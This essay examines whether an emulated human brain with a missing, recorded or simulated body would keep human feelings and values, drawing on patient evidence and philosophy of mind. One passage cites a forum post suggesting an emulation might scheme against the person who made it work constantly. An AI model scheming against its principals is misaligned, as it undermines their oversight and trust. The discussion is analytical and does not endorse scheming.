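Each variable must also be converted from the body model's units, such as millimetres of mercury for pressure, into the electrical spikes that a neuron model needs. In Muñoz Arias's simulated flies, the sensors in the leg joints could fire up to 200 times a second, a figure he guessed. When he tried 100, the leg no longer resisted a push. The wiring and the leg were unchanged, so an error in the conversion alone can remove a reflex.

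### From silence to a detailed body

The simplest option is to send no signals along the nerves, but the brain wouldn't treat their absence as neutral. Pressure sensors in the neck arteries fire less as blood pressure falls, so if they stopped firing, the brainstem would respond as if the pressure had collapsed. A modeller who provides no body also has to assume some level for the blood variables, because a brain without oxygen or sugar is dying. The modeller may do so without noticing, since equations for neurons usually assume a healthy supply.

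Minnick's simulated fly behaved oddly without stimulation. When the simulation started from rest with no smell, none of the cells that store memories of odours fired, but when a smell had already activated them, about two-thirds kept firing after it stopped. Human brains produce activity of their own, so an emulated one without input wouldn't simply go quiet, but it might settle into a pattern that no living brain shows.

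Another option is a constant resting input. Engineers would set each incoming nerve fibre to its average rate in a person sitting quietly, and hold the blood variables at normal levels. This would remove the false alarm, and steady background activity can greatly affect behaviour. When Minnick's team activated a steering neuron in a simulated fly that was receiving no smell, the fly turned away from that neuron's side. With the smell sensors active in the background, it turned towards that side, as real flies do. In real flies, such neurons work partly by reducing activity on one side, which can't happen in a network that is already silent.

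An emulated brain could probably do without a pulse, since people live for years with little or no pulse on implanted heart pumps that push blood in a steady stream. Their blood pressure still changes when they stand up or exert themselves, whereas a constant input to the emulation would not. If the emulation became frightened and its brainstem signaled for a faster heart, the input would still be that of a body at rest, as in the earlier example of interoceptive inference, in which a frightened brain receives evidence that the body is calm.

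A recording of the signals from a person's body would restore the variation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest recording the signals in a person's nerves and spinal cord, mainly to check whether a body model produces realistic ones. A recording could include breaths, meals and the changes of a whole night's sleep, and researchers could play it to several versions of an emulation and compare them. But it would not respond to the emulation. The recorded heart would speed up where the original person had climbed the stairs, even if the emulation was reading in bed, and would stay slow when the emulation heard bad news.

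Minnick's team tested the reverse mismatch, in which the commands to the body were fixed and the senses had no effect. They replayed each fly's own leg commands after turning its starting position by 30 degrees. With replayed commands, the flies reached 2 percent of the food, compared with 94 percent when the brain could respond to the new position. Bodily regulation involves the same kind of correction, so a recording would soon stop matching the emulation's needs once its circumstances differed from those recorded.

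A simplified body would react to the brain's signals, and a few dozen equations could cover the heart, blood vessels, breathing, blood sugar and temperature. This is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom mean by an adequate body. Muñoz Arias's experiments suggest that some reflexes still work with crude parts. He replaced the fly's muscles with various simulated motors, springs and artificial muscles, and the leg still resisted a push in 39 of 40 settings. But walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, depending on how quickly the parts could respond.

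People may mistakenly credit an emulated brain with effects that come from the rules of its simplified body, as in Minnick's odour experiment. If an engineer made the heart race whenever the emulated amygdala was active, the heart would pound at the right moments, but this would result from the engineer's theory of fear. A safer design would let the simulated heart respond only to the commands that a real heart receives through the vagus and sympathetic nerves.

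A detailed body would include organs with their own reflexes, a spinal cord, a gut, hormones and an immune system, all fitted to the particular person. The lack of biological data is a greater obstacle than the computing needed for muscles and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete set of muscles would need about a hundred trillion operations a second, and convincing surroundings several hundred trillion, which is a tiny part of what the brain would need. Designers could also leave out features such as pain from inflammation, which Sandberg and Bostrom think may be unnecessary, so even a detailed body might not be a copy of the original.

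### The blood-pressure reflex in numbers

The reflex that steadies blood pressure is a good test of a simulated body because it runs on every heartbeat and physiologists understand it well. In round figures, a resting person's heart beats once a second, and their blood pressure rises from 80 to 120 millimetres of mercury with each beat. About a tenth of a second after the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, the pulse starts to stretch the walls of arteries in the neck and chest, and nerve endings there fire in a burst. If one of these endings fires once a second for each millimetre above 80, it reaches 40 spikes a second at the peak and stops firing before the next beat.

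When the person stands up, the peak pressure falls to 100 and the same nerve ending reaches only 20 spikes a second. The brainstem then sends fewer spikes down the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. In a healthy adult, the gap between beats shortens by roughly 10 milliseconds for each millimetre of mercury that pressure falls, so a fall of 20 shortens it from 1 second to 0.8, and the heart rate rises from 60 to 75 beats a minute. This takes about half a second. The sympathetic commands travel down the spinal cord and begin to narrow the blood vessels after two or three seconds. A person with a complete spinal cord injury in the neck has only the vagal half of this reflex, as would an emulation without a spinal cord, unless the body model supplied the rest.

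Sandberg and Bostrom think that even early emulations will probably run at close to the speed of a real brain, unless limited computing power slows them down. Later ones might run much faster, and the brain could then run, say, a hundred times faster than the body model.

| Event | Delay for a living brain | Delay for the fast brain, in its own time |
|---|---|---|
| Next heartbeat | 1 second | 100 seconds |
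| Heart responds to the vagus nerve | 0.5 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| Blood vessels start to narrow | 2.5 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| Blood sugar peaks after a meal | 1 hour | About 4 days |

The vagal delay grows slightly less than a hundredfold because part of it, assumed here to be a tenth of a second, is brainstem processing, which would also run faster.

The incoming signal would fail first, because forty spikes a second in the body's time would reach the brain as one spike every 2.5 seconds. Neurons add up inputs that arrive within tens of milliseconds, so spikes this far apart would have almost no effect, and the brainstem would respond as if there were hardly any pressure. Engineers could fix this by making the interface send 40 spikes in each second of the brain's time. But each pulse would still last a hundred times too long, and neurons that normally respond to a brief rise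 would adapt to it.

The correction would also overshoot. Suppose that for every second the pressure stays low, the brainstem signals the blood vessels to raise it by another 2 millimetres. At normal speed, it has signalled for the full 20 after 10 seconds, but the pressure takes another 2.5 seconds to return to normal. By then the brainstem has signalled for 25, so the pressure rises 5 too high. The fast brain would get no response for 250 seconds of its own time, and by then would have signalled for 500. Real vessels would reach their limit long before that, and the pressure would swing from too low to far too high. A reflex that always gave the same response to the same pressure wouldn't have this problem, but the brain also has slower controls that build up or adapt over time.

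Emotions would also be out of step with the body. A fright that lasted five seconds for the fast brain would last a twentieth of a second for the body, less time than the heart needs to respond. For the brain, the pounding would begin more than half a minute after the fright had passed, when the person might be thinking about something else.

The obvious remedy is to run the body model a hundred times faster as well. This is easy for circulation, because the equations need little computing power. A robot body can't speed up like this, so a fast emulation would have to slow down to use one. The brain and body models also have to exchange signals often enough. Eon's did so every 15 milliseconds, which the company says may be too slow for some behaviours. Muñoz Arias found that even 0.1-millisecond steps in his body simulation made one motor seem to drift sideways, an error that shorter steps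 removed.

### Which organs modellers understand

Physiologists have modelled some organs for decades. In 1972 Arthur Guyton and his colleagues published a model of the circulation with several hundred equations, and its successor HumMod, from 2011, has about 5,000 variables covering many organs. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a blood sugar simulator as a substitute for animal trials of some automatic insulin systems. Knowledge of other organs is much less complete.

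| System | What models can already do | What an emulation would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | Predict pressure and heart rate during exercise, bleeding or standing up | The firing of the nerve fibres that report them |
| Breathing and blood gases | Predict oxygen and carbon dioxide with a few equations | Sensation from the airways and chest |
| Muscles and skeleton | Reproduce posture and many movements | The person's own spinal circuits |
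| Blood sugar and insulin | Predict the response to meals and insulin | The link to hunger and fullness |
| Stress, sex and thyroid hormones | Reproduce the cycles of one hormone system at a time | How the systems interact and act on brain cells |
| Gut | Reproduce the electrical waves that drive its muscles | Its own network of over 100 million neurons, its chemical sensors and its microbes |
| Immune signals | Follow a few messengers after a controlled dose of bacterial toxin | Ordinary infections, and the routes by which they change mood |

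The systems at the top of the table matter most for sudden fear, and those at the bottom for appetite, tiredness and low mood. A simulated body built with today's knowledge could therefore reproduce a racing heart far more accurately than the feeling of having flu or having eaten well.

Even the good body models have a gap where they would connect to the brain, because physiologists built them to predict clinical measurements such as arterial pressure, not the spikes that travel along a nerve. Recordings from the vagus nerve would be the best way to fill it. Without emulating a brain, researchers could record the nerve's traffic while a volunteer stood up, ate or recovered from a vaccination, simulate the same events in the body model, and compare the two sets of signals.

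## Whether an emulation without a normal body would keep human affect and values

Some writers on AI safety think that emulating a human brain would be a safer route to advanced AI than designing a mind from scratch, partly because the emulation would inherit human values. Nick Bostrom gave this as one of three reasons in *Superintelligence* (2014). Mineault and colleagues summarise his point in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), writing that since such simulations come from humans, "they should have similar motivations and values as humans". In 2017 Daniel Eth argued that emulation was probably the best path to safe AI, especially if researchers copied somebody unusually moral. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation would start with the original person's memories, personality and values.

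Mineault and colleagues caution that an emulation would also inherit human aggression and power-seeking, though they add that it only has to be safer than the alternatives. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) objects to Eth's proposal on the grounds that an emulated person might be less moral than the original, because their surroundings and abilities would be so different. The loss of a normal body would be one of the largest of these differences.

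### The argument from patients

Patients with spinal cord injury or locked-in syndrome seem to offer reassurance. The argument has three premises:

1. People who lose most of the signals between brain and body still feel emotions and still care about things.
2. An emulation without a body would lose the same signals.
3. An emulated brain would respond to the loss as a patient's brain does.

If all three are true, a bodiless emulation would go on feeling and caring. But each premise is weaker than it looks.

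People with a complete neck injury still receive signals through the vagus nerve, the face and the blood, and other patients keep other channels. Each loss seems tolerable alone, but losing every channel might not be, just as an aircraft with two engines can fly after losing either one but not both. The invented figures below show how strong a fear might be, out of 10, if it depended in different ways on four channels: the spinal cord, the vagus nerve, the face and the blood.

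| How fear depends on the four channels | One lost | Two lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain needs none of them | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Any one of them is enough | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The brain supplies 6 points and each channel adds 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Evidence from patients who have lost one or two channels of bodily feedback can't show which of the first two possibilities is correct, although the two imply opposite outcomes for an emulation with no bodily signals at all.

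Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome comes closer to a total loss of bodily feedback. The immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and in the worst cases a person spends weeks unable to move even their eyes, with little sensation and poor control of the heart. Doctors have mistaken such patients for brain-dead. In 2005 Valérie Cochen and colleagues found hallucinations, delusions, vivid dreams or similar disturbances in 31 percent of 139 people with the syndrome, compared with 16 percent of other patients in intensive care. Most of the 139 were much less severely affected than the worst cases, and illness and poor sleep can also cause hallucinations. Still, the result suggests that a mind largely cut off from its body continues to have feelings, though it may not stay well.

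The second premise fails because cutting a nerve does more than set an input to zero. When a living brain stops receiving a signal, its neurons change how easily they fire, and neighbouring inputs may take over the idle cells. An emulated brain would change in this way only if its makers had modelled how connections grow and weaken. With fixed connections, it would stay in the condition of someone who had just been injured. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on, among other things, whether their connections can change, and the lowest grade is for connections that never do.

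This also undermines the third premise, because most of the reassuring evidence comes from people who have had years to adapt. Bruno's locked-in patients had lived with the syndrome for a median of eight years. An emulation running a hundred times faster than a living brain could experience eight years in about a month, but it would still have to live through the bad early period. If its operators restarted it from the original scan every morning, each copy would wake up newly disabled and never adapt.

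Even successful adaptation may not preserve values. An emulation might reorder its priorities to fit whatever its operators allowed, as some locked-in patients have probably reordered theirs to fit what they could still do. If the operators gave it work but no company, it could come to care mostly about the work, and would truthfully report that it was satisfied. Its satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence that it still had the original person's values.

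The argument still works in a narrower case, where engineers give the emulated brain realistic signals from the vagus nerve, face and blood and leave out only those from the spinal cord. The second premise would then be true by design, and patients with spinal cord injuries in the neck would be good evidence about the emulation's affect and values, provided that the brain model was accurate and could adapt.

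### Feeling as the regulation of a living body

A more basic objection is that evidence from patients can't settle the question, because every patient still has a living body. On this view, feelings are part of how a body keeps itself alive, so a brain without a living body couldn't feel anything.

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio imagined a brain kept alive in a vat, with a machine sending realistic signals into its cut nerves (quoted in Thompson and Cosmelli 2011, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*). He suspected that the brain would have "some mind", but said that the machine would then be a "body surrogate", so the experiment would confirm that a normal mind needs bodily signals. He also doubted that the machine could match the bodily states that the brain's own judgements would normally trigger.

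Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, worked out what a vat would have to do to sustain a brain without its body. It would need a pump and a supply of oxygen, sugar and salts, and would have to adjust these to the brain from moment to moment, because active neurons need more blood and the brain produces most of its activity itself. They cite an estimate that the brain uses no more than 1 percent of its energy to respond to the outside world. The brain would also have to control the vat, as it now controls the release of sugar into the blood through the adrenal glands. They concluded that any working vat would be a substitute body. Since no one could remove the body while holding the brain's activity constant, they saw no good reason to say that the brain alone produces experience.

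The argument is strong for a living brain, but much of it doesn't carry over to software. A simulated neuron doesn't die without oxygen unless the programmer makes it. Cosmelli and Thompson also define a body by its organisation, not its materials, so a simulated body that regulated the brain and responded to its commands might satisfy much of their definition. But it couldn't take in real matter and energy to maintain itself, which they also require.

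In *Being You* (2021), Anil Seth argues that emotions are based on the brain's predictions about the body, and that the basic purpose of these predictions is to keep the body alive. A simulated heart can stop without anything dying. If Seth is right that life itself matters to emotion, even a perfect simulated body wouldn't help an emulation keep human affect.

### Identical signals

The usual reply is that the body affects experience only through the brain, so if the brain receives the same signals, it will do the same things and the person will feel the same. The philosopher Ned Block holds that anyone in the right brain state would have the experience, however that state came about, and Thomas Metzinger says much the same about a brain in a vat.

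Lawrence Shapiro argued against Damasio that a brain in a vat should have a normal mind if it receives exactly the signals it would receive in a body. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that identical signals don't guarantee identical activity. They argue that tiny differences inside a brain grow quickly and that most bodily signals are consequences of what the brain has just done, so a machine could never keep the activity of a brain in a vat identical to that of a brain in a body.

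A software brain removes that difficulty. Suppose engineers run an emulation with a detailed simulated body and log every signal between the body and the brain. The emulated person gets bad news, their simulated heart races, and they say they are frightened. The engineers then restart the brain from the same saved state, with the same random numbers, and feed it the logged signals in place of the body. The brain goes through exactly the same steps, and the person says they are frightened at the same moment.

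In the second run, however, the brain isn't regulating anything. Somebody who thinks feeling consists in regulation has to say the fear has disappeared, although nothing has changed in the brain or in what the person says. Thompson and Cosmelli accept a similar conclusion for a living brain. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which might make all the movements of digestion without digesting anything. Seth could say that neither run contains any fear. These positions are consistent, but they imply that a person could lose their feelings without noticing.

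David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this kind of unnoticed loss is implausible. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would behave the same throughout. If their experience faded during the process, they would be badly wrong about their own mind while reasoning well about everything else. Chalmers concluded that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, which he called the principle of organisational invariance.

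The principle leaves open which system must keep its organisation. In the second run, the brain keeps its organisation, but the loop between brain and body doesn't. Chalmers's argument therefore counts more against the view that experience needs living cells than against the view that it needs a working loop. It also doesn't show that an emulation with a crude substitute body would have the same experience, because the body's signals would differ from the originals.

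In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) regards the missing body as a minor problem, because he thinks anyone able to copy a whole brain could easily add senses, movement and objects to interact with. He worries instead about the chemistry inside the brain. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other signalling molecules that can change how a neuron fires, as well as steroid hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. Drugs can make a person calm or sleepy, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

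His objection also limits the reply about identical signals, because the same signals produce the same activity only in a brain that can receive them. A body model might release exactly the right amount of cortisol, a stress hormone, into the simulated blood, but the cortisol would have no effect if the brain model had no receptors for it.

### Whether it feels and whether it acts well

An emulation might act on human values without feeling anything, or feel a great deal and act badly. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that even an accurate emulation isn't necessarily conscious, unless consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it's made of. People who want safe AI care most about how an emulation would act, but the emulation's welfare depends on whether it feels.

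Mandelbaum argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If an emulation couldn't feel, it might not want anything, and would then have no reason to do any work. It could still calculate, but nobody would know how to motivate it. It might not even have beliefs, since on many theories a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of Mandelbaum's three main claims were true but long known, and that the third was false. Mandelbaum's argument about motivation works against an emulation whose chemistry is missing, because that emulation wouldn't reach for a glass of water when a thirsty person would. It has less force against a complete emulation that is unconscious. If the emulation reproduces whatever makes a thirsty person reach for the glass, it will reach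 for it too, even if a philosopher declines to call this a desire because nothing is felt.

Evidence from patients bears only on how an emulation would act. Patients are conscious, living people, so studying them can't show whether software can feel. People with much less bodily arousal can still decide sensibly and take others' feelings into account, but the evidence that their deeper values survive is mostly indirect.

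If an emulation has feelings, they could also change how it behaves. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, uses emulation as proof that a more intelligent agent could in principle share a less intelligent one's goals almost perfectly. It adds that an emulation might scheme against the original person if, for example, that person forced it to work constantly. The emulation might do so even with entirely human values, since many humans would do the same in its place.

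### What patients predict for each kind of body

No patient has lost every signal from the body, as an emulation with silent nerves would, and only the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome come close. The evidence is better for the loss of one important signal, blood pressure. In 1993 David Robertson and colleagues described 11 people who had lost the reflex that steadies blood pressure, through damage from causes such as neck surgery or radiation. Their blood pressure and heart rate surged together, with headaches, sweating and emotional instability. An emulation would have no blood pressure, but its brainstem would react to the missing signal as if blood pressure had fallen. From these patients we can predict agitation and possibly hallucination in the short term, but not whether an emulated brain would eventually settle down.

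People with pure autonomic failure are the closest match to an emulation that receives a constant resting signal in place of normal bodily feedback, since their bodies stay calm whatever frightens them. They lose little emotion, so a constant signal should weaken sudden fear slightly and leave grief, affection and worry mostly intact. But these patients fell ill gradually, and they still get hungry and tired and feel their muscles tense and their faces move. Nobody has lived for years with blood sugar, hormones and temperature fixed at one level, so we can't predict from patients what would happen to appetite, sexual desire, or the daily rise and fall of mood.

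**A recording.** Autonomic dysreflexia gives some idea of what it would be like to receive recorded bodily signals, because it also causes arousal unrelated to the person's thoughts. An emulation that had been told about the recording might learn to ignore a heart that raced for no reason. Early on, it would probably be more anxious, particularly if something in its surroundings already seemed risky. Evidence from patients doesn't show how drives would be affected. With a recorded body, eating wouldn't relieve hunger, which would end only at the point in the recording when the original person had eaten.

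Heart-transplant patients show how much error in bodily feedback a brain can tolerate. A transplanted heart starts with no nerve connections, so in a fright it speeds up only when adrenaline arrives in the blood. In 1992 Brigitta Bunzel and colleagues asked 47 such patients in Vienna whether their personality had changed. Seventy-nine percent said no, most of the others blamed the experience of nearly dying, and only three attributed a change to the new heart. People aren't good judges of changes in themselves, but a heart that responds late or imprecisely evidently doesn't ruin emotional life. An emulation with a responsive model of the heart, breathing and blood chemistry should therefore keep most of its feelings. If it also had no limbs or face, locked-in patients would be the better comparison, and their experience suggests that many people would find life acceptable after a difficult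 start. We can't predict from patients the effect of leaving out the immune system or most of the gut's hormones, because theirs still work.

If an emulation had a detailed simulated body, the evidence from patients with spinal cord injury or locked-in syndrome would not apply to it, because it would have lost none of the bodily feedback that they have lost. Any difference between its feelings and the original person's would come from errors in the models, or from the fact that neither its body nor its brain was alive. Experiments could test for errors in the models, but Seth and Chalmers disagree about whether being alive matters.

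### Who controls the settings

Whoever runs an emulation can change its simulated body. *Uploading Brain into Computer* warns that an emulation could be used as a weapon with human intelligence and no need for sleep or rest. Changing the body alone probably wouldn't remove the need for sleep, because much of it arises in the brain, so an accurate emulation would still get tired even if its simulated muscles didn't.

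Hunger would be easier to remove, because an operator could hold blood sugar and gut hormones at the levels that follow a meal. Pain from the body would also stop if the operator blocked the fibres that carry it, but pain that the brain produces, such as phantom limb pain, would continue.

Fear is the hardest emotion to switch off by controlling the simulated body. Keeping the heart calm would make a fright less intense, but the person would still know they were in danger and mind it. An operator who controlled only the body could terrify an emulated person much more reliably than calm them. Raising the carbon dioxide in the blood frightened even women who had lost the amygdala, and an accurate emulation could not avoid this by holding its breath.

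The simulated blood could also carry simulated drugs. If the brain model included opioid receptors, an operator could release morphine every time the emulation finished a task, at no cost and without running out. People with addictions often want a drug they don't value and wish they didn't want. An emulation treated this way might work hard for the next dose while its considered values stayed the same, and observers could no longer infer those values from its behaviour.

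Removing an unpleasant state might affect how the emulation treats other people. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people born without the ability to feel pain. When the participants couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction, they rated injuries in video clips as less painful than healthy people did, although they recognised pain in faces about as well as healthy people. An emulated adult would remember pain, so removing it might have little effect. But copies that ran for decades without pain would have to judge by older and older memories of it.

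These possibilities weaken the safety argument for emulation, which relies on the values the person had when researchers scanned their brain. After the scan, operators could reshape the person's motives by changing the body's settings, without directly altering any neurons. A sensible minimum would be a permanent log of every such change, which the emulation itself could read.

### Tests that researchers could run

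An emulation that matches the original's resting brain activity may still be wrong, because many different models can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge emulations by how they behave in a body and how they respond to controlled disturbances. *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) also recommends functional tests, to decide how much biological detail a model needs. The body offers a convenient set of disturbances for testing emotion.

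The original person would have to take the tests before the scan, because current methods of mapping a brain's wiring destroy it. In one test, the person could give speeches in front of judges after taking either a beta-blocker or a placebo, and rate their anxiety each time. The emulation would later do the same with the drug's effect on the heart simulated. Researchers should choose a beta-blocker that barely enters the brain, such as nadolol, so that both experiments change only the body.

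| Effect on the emulation's anxiety | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls about as much as the person's did | The emulated brain uses signals from the heart much as the original did |
| Falls much more | The emulated brain relies on those signals too heavily, or the body model blocks more than the drug does |
| Doesn't change, although the person's fell | The signals from the simulated heart aren't reaching the emulated brain, or it ignores them |

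The emulation could repeat the speech hundreds of times from the same saved state with no practice effect, which the original person couldn't do. If the drug lowered a person's anxiety by one point on average, and the difference between a drug day and a placebo day had a standard deviation of two points, it would take about 34 pairs of speeches to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Few people would agree to give that many, and those who did would get used to the judges.

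Carbon dioxide would need fewer repetitions because its effects are stronger. The person would breathe air with several concentrations of the gas and report how frightened and breathless they felt. Researchers would then raise the carbon dioxide in the emulation's simulated blood to match. Healthy people vary widely in how they react to the gas, so the emulation has to be compared with the person it copies. The simulated lungs must also work, because a living person can clear the gas by breathing harder, while an emulation held at a fixed level would go on suffocating. The emulation should be able to stop the test at any time, as a human volunteer can.

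Values need other tests, and E.V.R.'s case shows that a questionnaire isn't enough. Researchers could record how the original spends money, keeps promises and treats people who can't repay a favour, then give the emulation similar choices with real consequences. Friends and relatives could talk to the emulation for weeks and say where it seemed unlike the original. The original should also take every test twice, about a month apart. If they ranked their own priorities the same way only 80 percent of the time, researchers shouldn't expect the emulation to agree with them more often than that.

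Researchers could also simulate the patients' injuries by giving the emulation a detailed body and then blocking the signals, in both directions, that a complete neck injury blocks. If the model is right, the emulation should report that fear feels less bodily, while its worries and its wish to escape stay about as strong. Blocking the signals at the sacral level instead should change fear much less. If its fear disappeared altogether after the virtual neck injury, the emulated brain would depend on the body more than a human brain does.

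None of these tests would show that the emulation felt anything. An accurate copy would report fear whether or not it was conscious, because the original would have reported it.
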